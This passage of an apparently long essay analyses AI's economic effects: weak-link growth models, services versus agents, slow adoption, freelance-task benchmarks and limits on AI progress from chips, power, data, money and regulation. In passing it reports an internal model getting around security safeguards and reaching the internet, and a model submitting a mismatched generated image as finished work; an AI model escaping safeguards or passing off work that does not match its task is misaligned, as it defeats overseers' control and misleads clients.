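The argument from demand is strongest for an economy that serves consumers. An owner who reinvests profits in robots, chips and power stations could keep finding things to buy, and so could a government that wants more weapons. Output could then grow very fast while consumers' lives changed much less. Some of the tasks that take longest to automate, such as running a kindergarten, may have little effect on how quickly factories can build more factories.

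### How the limit could give way

For a long time, neither side of the argument offered many numbers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) criticized many bottleneck objections for not saying how much growth the bottlenecks would allow. *Weak point in most important century full automation*, a post on Cold Takes, a blog that argues for explosive growth, acknowledged that it had not convincingly shown how AI would avoid bottlenecks that depend on people. Jones and Tonetti have now supplied numbers, so critics can say which ones they reject.

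The speed of automation is the easiest of these to question. Bayesian Investor points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too soon to show what general-purpose AI can do. The blog predicts that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Its main evidence is the rise in METR's time horizons. It assumes this trend will carry over to physical work, which is a large assumption because METR's tasks are done on computers. But the complaint about the data is fair. Past machines each did one job or a few, so the speed at which engineers built them, one after another, may be a poor guide to the effect of a machine that can learn a new job by itself. The fast simulation only partly answers this complaint, because its speed of automation is also based on history.

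History supports Jones's view that the last few difficulties in automating a task can take a long time to overcome. His example is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 driverless vehicle race organized by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads the benefit of every new idea across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real companies would aim their research at the bottleneck, where it would be most profitable. As everything else gets cheaper, the remaining human tasks earn a growing share of income, and so does anyone who automates them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model where machines learn from data. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation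 keeps spreading. This seems to me the best of the economic replies, although a large reward for solving a problem doesn't mean that anyone can solve it.

Firms can also reorganize work to avoid a scarce task. A builder who can't find electricians to rewire old houses may put up new ones with wiring installed at the factory, which reduces the need for the electrician's task without automating it. The model leaves out this possibility because its list of tasks is fixed, and a new invention is only a new way of doing an old task, as when a tractor replaces an ox. Coey adds that people and machines often do a task together, so AI could make a nurse or an electrician more productive without replacing either. In the model, better machines don't improve people's skill at the tasks they still do.

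Reorganization of this kind would show up as a higher elasticity (σ). In the table, with 90 per cent of the economy automated, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain from 2.7 times to ten times. Firms usually find more substitutes when they have years to look, so the long-run elasticity may well be higher than the estimates.

The elasticity of substitution between remote and on-site work could also fall. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* considers an economy that replaces on-site work with remote work, which AI could supply in huge amounts. Only some stages of a supply chain can make good use of the extra remote work. The other stages may be too small to notice at first, but they make up more of the total cost as the output of the easier stages becomes plentiful. The economy as a whole then behaves as if its elasticity had dropped. An elasticity measured before AI is widespread may therefore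 be too high afterward.

### Whether there is a threshold

The level of output has no threshold in this model. The gain, 1/(1 − s), rises smoothly, though it becomes very steep as s approaches 1. Going from no automation to 50 per cent doubles output, and so does going from 98 to 99 per cent.

By Jones and Tonetti's formula, if 5 per cent of tasks always need people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, unlimited output in the other 95 per cent raises total output about 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people become more productive at the remaining tasks. If machines can eventually do every task, including research, growth explodes.

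There is also a case in between, where people's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The result then depends on speed. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate test:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of output. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. If h is 0.5 per cent, g is 3 per cent and σ is 0.3, this happens only when x is above 1.75 per cent a year. The estimate of x is 1.7 per cent for private business since 1950 and about 4 per cent for the computer industry.

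So the historical economy is almost exactly on the line between steady and explosive growth, and where it falls depends on ChatGPT's estimates of what machines could do in past decades. An error of a few per cent in those estimates would change the long-run forecast from steady growth to explosive growth, though it would barely change the forecast for the next fifty years. The result is consistent with Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' finding that having some tasks only humans can do does not have to prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

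All these conditions concern coverage, the range of tasks that machines can do at a competitive price, rather than how intelligent the machines are. An AI with unlimited ability in half the economy would raise output by roughly 20% to 100% if σ is between 0.2 and 0.5 and the people it replaced stayed idle. Machines that could do every job, even if no better than an ordinary worker, would remove the limit.

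A very capable AI might speed up the automation of the remaining jobs by designing cheaper robots or learning unfamiliar work with little practice. An intelligence explosion might produce such an AI years earlier than ordinary research would. The AI's effect on growth would then depend on how many of those jobs it could take over, including the ones on building sites and in nursing homes.

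## How specialised systems and slow adoption could change the economy gradually

AI might take over jobs one kind at a time, with a separate system for each, and employers might need decades to adopt those systems. Neither possibility requires a single machine that keeps rewriting itself, which is how many people picture an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. Progress through separate systems could still be very fast.

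### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) called the first possibility Comprehensive AI Services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation system, for example, might contain more knowledge of history and chemistry than any person has, because that knowledge improves its translations, but it takes in text, returns text and stops.

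The breadth comes from services that develop other services. Suppose a hospital wants a system to read a new type of scan. Some services would work out what the doctors need and propose designs, others would build and test the system, and another would monitor it in use. If they could do this for any task people requested, the collection would be as capable as a general-purpose mind, although no single service would be.

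Drexler also separates learning from doing. People do both with the same brain, but a developer can train a driving system on data from a whole fleet and then install a fixed version in every car, so the cars don't have to modify themselves.

AI research is also a set of tasks, such as designing training algorithms and testing new models. If AI can eventually do every human task, it can do these too. Many separate AI tools would then help develop better ones. Drexler argues that a self-transforming agent would be harder to build, because it would have to combine all this work in one system, and that it would have no natural role in the process.

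This removes the single agent, but progress could still accelerate. Drexler calls the automation of research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, with no obvious limit on its pace. Jones's growth equation gives the same result whether one machine or ten thousand tools do the research, so a world of AI services could go through an intelligence explosion or develop at an ordinary speed.

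### Whether buyers want agents

The main objection is that customers would prefer agents to specialised services. Someone who wants to get richer would rather hand over the whole problem than order a market analysis, a website and a set of accounts from three different services. Drexler, however, expected agents with open-ended goals to offer little that services could not.

People now give AI open-ended jobs. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales staff which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. That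 year has barely started, so nobody knows whether the business will make money.

The services picture also seems wrong about specialisation. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. The model that planned Mollick's business can also write games and make videos, whereas readers of the report could easily have imagined a new model trained from scratch for each task.

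Even so, the agents of 2026 have a lot in common with services. Most work on a particular job within a budget, and Anthropic releases Fable in numbered versions, so a customer's agent does not become cleverer overnight. Many buyers do not yet use agents at all. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86 per cent of the small-business owners who used AI relied on chatbots and only 18 per cent used agents. The objection is right about what people want, but an agent can run a business without redesigning itself to become more capable.

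### From a method to a changed workplace

The second position, which the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue for in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is that AI will change the economy about as gradually as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish between the invention of a method, its use in products, and diffusion, which is the spread of those products through the economy. Narayanan's slides of the same title, based on the essay, give an example of each stage.

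| Stage | Example | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | The difficulty of research |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making the method reliable and useful enough to sell |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning what the product is good for |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Changing organisations, rules and habits |

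AI methods can improve quickly while their use in the economy barely grows. A model that gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time may come top of a benchmark, but a shop that let it issue refunds unsupervised would make a mistake with about one customer in twenty. In fields where errors are dangerous, such as medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag behind capability by decades, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it can happen.

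Electric motors are the classic precedent. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in a new building. In the United States this change took until the 1920s, about forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Better motors alone would not have sped this up much, because managers had to discover a new way to run a factory and workers had to learn it.

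Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in 2025. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they deny that AI will cross any capability threshold that suddenly transforms the economy. *Could AI slow science?* applies similar reasoning to research, where more papers do not necessarily mean more progress.

Unlike the electric motor, AI can do some of the work of adapting a business to use it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Old software is one obstacle to adopting AI. In Germany, 47 per cent of firms that had considered AI but were not using it cited incompatible equipment or software, according to official statistics reported in etailment's *KI-Nutzung 2026* (2026). Firms could give more than one reason. A good AI adviser could also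 help with the lack of knowledge that 65 per cent mentioned, but it could do less about legal uncertainty, which 60 per cent mentioned.

A more serious difficulty for the "normal technology" view is that slow adoption would barely hold back AI research, because the companies that do it already use AI for everything they can. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore probably delay the economic effects of an intelligence explosion, but it is a poor reason to expect no explosion. The delay could also be shorter than it was for electricity if the resulting AI could start new companies, so that adoption didn't depend on old ones changing.

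oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but its forecast can be checked against what companies are doing.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, and was 25.0 per cent at the start of November.

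The last figure is slightly less comparable because the Bureau had changed its question. After an executive order in September, it began asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. The share of firms that did not know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

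Larger firms are much more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated a recent average of 40.7 per cent for American firms with at least 250 employees. etailment reports that use among German firms with ten or more employees rose from 26 to 37 per cent in a year, and reached 73 per cent among those with 250 or more.

Counting firms makes adoption look lower than counting workers does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of American firms used AI last winter, or 32 per cent when firms were weighted by the size of their workforce. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) notes that about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them presumably worked for firms that had not officially adopted AI.

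These figures don't measure how much work AI does. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses in August, only 18 per cent of the AI users had fully integrated it into their core operations, and 84 per cent had seen no change in their workforce (Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). The owners surveyed had all been through a Goldman Sachs business programme, so they are probably keener than most.

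So far, the adoption figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well. Trying AI is easy and has spread fast, but few businesses have reorganised around it. However, the executives answered the survey before the best models of 2026 came out, and their answers about the past three years mostly reflect the effect of much weaker AI.

### What AI can do on paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a better measure of what current models could do. It contains 240 freelance projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis, which took freelancers an average of 29 hours each. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

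In October 2025 the best AI agent successfully completed 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. The record had risen to 15.8 per cent by July 2026, and on 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). The next best model completed 21.3 per cent. The record rose quickly, increasing sixteenfold in thirteen months, while the share of American firms using AI rose by less than half.

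The index does not show that AI can do 41 per cent of remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to people, waiting for results or physical labour. Many jobs consist largely of these activities. The final set of projects also covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork.

Passing is also different from being worth buying. The median project cost $200, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a limit of $150 per project for an earlier Fable model. Suppose a client spent the full $150 on every attempt, 41.3 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the client then paid a freelancer to do the rest. The expected cost of a $200 project would be

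150 + 0.587 × 200 = $267

which is more than hiring the freelancer in the first place. For a project at the average price of $633, the total would be about $521, a saving of 18 per cent. Many attempts cost less than the limit, and prices are falling, so this is a pessimistic case. But it also assumes that the client can tell good work from bad for nothing. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on two new models, it accepted two to three times as much of their work as human judges did. One model had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, that did not match its crude 3D model.

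The index also makes it harder to predict automation from METR's time horizons. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, yet failed to transcribe music that a professional could write down quickly. A model with a 27-hour horizon on software tasks may therefore fail at a one-hour job of another kind.

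Epoch AI's tests on its own work give a similar impression. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research, and the leading models scored 65 per cent on average. In November, Hong (2026) tried the newest models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model that gets two-thirds of each task right still needs someone to find and fix the rest.

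### Famous theorems and ordinary jobs

Meanwhile, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He found the proof with Claude, and a computer checked every step. Anthropic's new models also took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

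AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail at most freelance projects because the two kinds of work have different requirements. A theorem needs only one successful proof, so a thousand failed attempts hardly matter if a computer confirms the next one. A payroll has to be right every month, and often nobody can check the result without redoing much of the work. A proof also needs no customer, licence or connection to a company's old database.

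Mathematics often turns out to be useful later, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not itself treat patients or build houses. AI has therefore come close to Vinge's singularity in parts of mathematics, doing things no human could do, without visibly changing economic growth. Its mathematical results are good evidence of how far AI can go when it can check its own answers, but weak evidence of how soon it will do most jobs.

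### If the models stopped improving today

Even if AI models never improved beyond those of late 2026, a possibility that appears in official scenarios, automation would continue for a long time because firms use so little of what the models can do. Firms could also get better results from the same models, as the Center for AI Safety did with its agents by adding a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

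No published study directly estimates how much automation would follow, but we can make a rough calculation from the evidence. Jones takes cognitive labour to be half of the economy's inputs. If AI could take over 41 per cent of that labour, the proportion of projects that Fable 5.2 completed, that would be about 20 per cent of the economy. This estimate is generous because the index leaves out much difficult work, and halving it to allow for this gives 10 per cent.

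The weak-link formula then gives the increase in total output if those tasks became free and unlimited. The ranges below cover elasticities of substitution between tasks from 0.2 to 0.5. The last column assumes that all income is wages and that displaced workers are equally good at the remaining jobs.

| Share of the economy that AI takes over | Gain if displaced workers stay idle | Gain if they move to other tasks |
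|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 to 11% | 14 to 23% |
| 20% | 6 to 25% | 32 to 56% |

Executives expect something near the lower half of this table. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives who predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over three years. If that rate continued for twenty years, the gain would be about 10 per cent. The executives presumably expected AI to improve in the meantime, but they had not seen the models released later that year.

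The timing of firms' first use of AI is easier to estimate than the timing of deep use. If the share of American firms using AI kept rising by about 8 percentage points a year, it would reach 90 per cent in eight years. An S-shaped curve through the same figures reaches that level in about seven. Firms seem able to predict their own adoption over short periods. TechInformed describes a government study in which just over 20 per cent of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were. Forecasts over seven or eight years are less certain, and a halt in AI progress could speed up or slow down adoption. Some firms would stop waiting for a better model, while others would lose interest.

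Reorganising work would take longer. Ten to twenty years seems reasonable for most of the gain, since software is easier to replace than a factory building. Medicine, government and other heavily regulated work might take as long as electrification did. Even the largest figure in the table, spread over twenty years, would add only about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth. That would roughly double the American growth rate over those years, and then the effect would end. The smallest would add little more than a tenth of a point a year, which would be hard to detect in the statistics.

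Today's models could make many countries noticeably richer and put a lot of people out of work without becoming more capable. They would probably not transform the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, because most of the remaining work is physical, involves other people or requires more reliability than today's models have. A transformation on that scale would require AI to keep improving, though possibly no faster than it did in 2026.

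## What could make AI progress level off

AI companies need more chips, electricity, data and money each year to keep improving their models at the present pace, and any of these could run short. Governments could also order the companies to slow down or stop.

"Levelling off" can mean a slowdown, a pause or a lasting ceiling. METR's time horizon for the best public models was 27 hours in November 2026 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. On that trend it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in 22 months. If each doubling took twice as long, it would take 45 months. If progress paused for six months and then fully resumed, it would take 28 months. Only a lasting ceiling below 2,000 hours would be a capability plateau.

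### Why the trend can't show where the ceiling is

On an S-shaped curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has reached. At 5 per cent of the ceiling, it is only 5 per cent lower than it would be with no ceiling. The table shows a hypothetical time horizon that starts at one hour and would double every four months without a ceiling.

| Ceiling | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
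|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 7.5 hours | 39 | 84 | 98 |
| 1,000 hours | 7.9 | 60 | 339 | 804 |
| 10,000 hours | 8.0 | 64 | 487 | 2,906 |
| None | 8.0 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 |

After one year, nobody could tell these futures apart. After two years, the lowest ceiling is obvious, but a ceiling of 1,000 hours lowers the figure by only 6 per cent, much less than the error in real measurements.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data left an uncertainty of a little under 10 per cent in the doubling time. If a slowdown of 10 per cent can go unnoticed, the ceiling could be anywhere above 270 hours, ten times the present horizon. AI would reach 270 hours in about a year at the current pace, so today's data may not reveal whether it will hit a ceiling within about that time. Real progress need not follow this formula, and might stop more abruptly.

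Flat test scores can make AI progress seem to have levelled off when it hasn't. If scores stop rising near 100 per cent, the test has become too easy to measure the model's limits. A more useful approach is to look at the inputs to AI progress and ask how long their supply can keep growing.

### Chips and electricity

The AI boom began with a large reserve of unused capacity, which the industry can use up only once. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

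Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, show up in the figures.

Growth of 2.5-fold a year is still extremely fast. Even if sales stopped growing tomorrow, the total stock of computing power would keep rising, by about 60 per cent in the first year, 38 per cent in the second and 27 per cent in the third. If chips last six years, the stock would level off at 3.6 times its present size. Better algorithms could still raise capability after that, though companies would run fewer experiments to find them than they are used to.

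Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, faster than chip sales. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI attributes the increase largely to newer chips and expects the pace to slow. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.5-fold one, because it covers every chip sold to date instead of new sales. Still, the growth means companies can put many more agents to work on a problem even if they can't train a much larger model.

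Electricity could run short before chips do. AI hardware needed over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compared the demand to New York State's. In a shortage, finished chips would sit unused until they could be connected to power, and the biggest new data centres would open later than planned. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so no such shortage has happened on a large scale.

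Local opposition to data centres may become a bigger obstacle to AI progress than engineering. In November, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. Companies can build elsewhere, so for now this opposition probably makes computing capacity slower and more expensive to add without capping it.

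### Training data and the returns to scaling

The amount of data used to train leading models has grown 2.6-fold a year since 2010, according to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026). At that rate, a reserve of text ten times the size of today's biggest training set would last about two and a half years.

Developers can also use better data instead of more. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by training small models on every combination of public data sets and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Much of the improvement in data came from choosing and cleaning text more carefully, so developers can make progress without finding more text. But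 the experiments used very little computing power and mostly multiple-choice tests, and nobody knows whether the same gains carry over to the largest models. The gains from careful cleaning must also shrink eventually.

Extra data and computing power could also stop helping. Researchers have found that models improve predictably as they get bigger and train on more data, a pattern they call scaling laws. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these laws describe past trends and do not guarantee that further scaling will be useful.

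Even if a scaling law holds, further progress can require very large increases in computing power. If each tenfold increase removed 10 per cent of a model's remaining errors, halving the errors would take nearly four million times as much computing power. That would take 11 years if training compute grew fourfold a year, and more than 16 if it grew 2.5-fold. Actual progress has been faster because algorithms and data have also improved.

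AI progress could level off if some errors persist no matter how long models are trained. A model that makes one fatal mistake in every 10,000 steps, on average, has an even chance of getting through about 6,900 steps. If its error rate had stopped falling, longer training wouldn't help it get further, but teaching it to notice and correct its mistakes would. Hobbs and colleagues describe a related worry, that today's systems may rely mainly on sophisticated memorisation and so could stop improving unless they learn to reason more flexibly. Researchers disagree about this, and there is evidence that advanced models reason to some extent.

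Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In November 2026, the panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University, concluded that scaling had produced the main advances since 2021, but that new, high-quality data was running short and computing for the largest models cost too much. The panel expects developers to rely more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models longer to reason.

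This judgement is about a method, and it came in a year of very large gains. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as Understanding AI reported. Earlier in the year, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found no plateau in capability. Smith (2026) notes in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the panel itself expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the pace continues.

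The two views are compatible if developers moved to a new source of progress before the old one ran out. The new source, training models to reason, has its own limits. A company that uses 1 per cent of its training compute for this can increase the amount tenfold by taking chips from other work, but once the share reaches half, it can at most double the amount without more chips. Hobbs and colleagues expected growth in this kind of training to slow by 2026 for that reason. METR's November figures show no slowdown in capability growth yet, but if one comes, this limit is a likely cause.

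Predictions that scaling is nearly finished have a poor record. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) describes a Stanford talk on the AI100 report that raised the question of why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling would go. Scaling could still reach a limit, even though earlier predictions of one were wrong.

### Money

Shortages of chips and data make progress more expensive, and AI companies already spend much more than they earn. OpenAI could spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, on revenue of about $35 billion, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). It would then be spending roughly $2.30 for every dollar of revenue.

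Revenue, investment and better models now reinforce one another, but this loop would reverse if revenue fell short of investors' expectations. Investors would charge more for loans, so cloud companies would order fewer chips, and AI companies would run fewer experiments and smaller training runs. Their next models would improve less, giving customers less reason to pay more, and revenue would fall short again.

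The industry has become more exposed to this. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need lenders, shareholders or savings to cover the difference. Világgazdaság puts AI-related borrowing in 2026 at over $500 billion. In three months, the premium that investors demand for the risk of lending rose by 1.78 percentage points for Oracle and 5.57 points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. CoreWeave's increase would add $557 million a year to the cost of a new $10 billion loan.

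So far, bond investors are mainly worried about companies that depend on outside money. If they began to demand much higher yields from companies with plenty of cash, or if chip orders fell, the slowdown would probably have started. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls revenue growth historically rapid, though the AI100 panel concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". At an industry summit in November, 80 per cent of respondents to a poll by the newsletter Newcomer thought AI was in a bubble.

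Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks AI research could hit an unforeseen difficulty that stalls progress and sets off a financial crash, because investors have put in trillions of dollars expecting steady advances. He considers such a stall unlikely, Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*.

A crash would be more likely to slow or pause AI progress than to put a ceiling on it. Researchers would keep what they had learned, and somebody could buy the chips cheaply and start again. AI companies could also save a lot by training less. Only 27 per cent of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving use that brought in revenue, and most of the rest went to training, research and free users. But a company that stopped training while others continued would soon lose customers to cheaper rivals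 with equally good models, so companies have reason to keep training as long as they can borrow the money.

### Work that is physical or hard to check

AI could also run short of tasks it can practise, as Reed argued. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to sell training data, thinks a computer can't easily grade most valuable work. Even if a developer records an expert doing a job well, it is hard to tell which other methods would have worked. Ho expects AI companies to spend over $100 billion collecting such data, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his example is fair. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at only about 30 per cent of complex bioinformatics analyses.

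Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, suspects with about 40 per cent confidence that recent models are getting better at code and mathematics while their writing and simple logic stagnate or decline. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks that language models are poor at inventing explanations nobody has put into words before, and that they may need a model of the world for trying out experiments.

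If they are right, different AI capabilities will have different limits. AI might prove theorems far beyond human reach and still be unable to run a building site. Automation would then level off while some capabilities kept improving, and the tasks left to people would limit output, as in the weak-link model.

Several generations of models with rising scores in mathematics and flat scores elsewhere would be a strong sign of this. The gains so far on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judges, are evidence against it. But the index leaves out physical work and talking to clients, where a plateau seems most plausible. Hobbs and colleagues list physical tasks, social interaction and learning on the job among AI's main weaknesses, but their evidence stops in October 2025, before most of the gains on the index.

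### Limits that people impose

Governments and courts could stop progress that was still technically possible and affordable. None of the American bills in this table is law, and the lawsuit is undecided.

| Measure | What it could stop | Effect on progress if it worked |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Capability growth above a set rate, fully automated AI research, and the use of a dangerous model even inside the company that made it | Slower rate |
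| MONITOR Act | The release of an advanced model without approval | Delay for individual models |
| FRONTIER Act | Models that the government finds dangerous | Delay for individual models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development until a new department sets safeguards, and superintelligence permanently | Pause, then a ceiling |
| California lawsuit | New models from five American companies | Pause for those companies |
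| British proposal for an international agreement | Nothing until countries agree on terms | Depends on the terms |

The SAFE AI Act would be the first of these to limit the pace of progress directly, by letting a government body cap how fast capabilities or the inputs to AI development grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Eighteen months is long enough for METR's time horizon to double five times, from 27 hours to over 860.

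Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence is the only one of the four bills intended to create a lasting ceiling on AI capability. *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026) describes it alongside several milder proposals. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to push for AI laws, but considers the laws' scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House. State laws are further along, but those described in Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* cover matters such as incident reports and audits, and don't cap capability.

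Four non-profit groups brought the lawsuit on 12 November under California's law against unfair business practices. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they want a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that the suit targets future development and would not by itself shut down existing chatbots, so firms could go on automating work with the models they have. An order against five American companies would also not stop Chinese ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives Anthropic's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If Chinese developers kept up their pace without new American models to learn from, they would reach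 the frozen American level within about a year.

Some AI companies have already chosen to delay training. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research to improve later ones.

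Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that a law could set this wait at 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A 90-day wait would allow about four rounds of self-improvement a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* implies that this limit would rule out a finite-time singularity, at least among companies that obey the law, but would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Amodei opposes a complete stop, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable".

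A pause may also delay progress by less than its full length. If companies stopped training for six months but the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would restart with 58 per cent more computing power than they had when they stopped. The first models after the pause could then make up some of the lost progress quickly.

A lasting cap on AI capability would need agreement between countries, since otherwise a developer abroad could exceed it. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks. Those terms could slow companies that want to fully automate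 their research, but they would not cap capability.

Enforcing a cap would also get harder over time. Inspectors can find the enormous data centres that the most capable models need today. But Lermen cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been halving every eight months. If that continued for five years, a developer could build an equally capable model with about 1/180 of the chips.

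## Government and OECD scenarios in which AI progress stalls or slows by 2030

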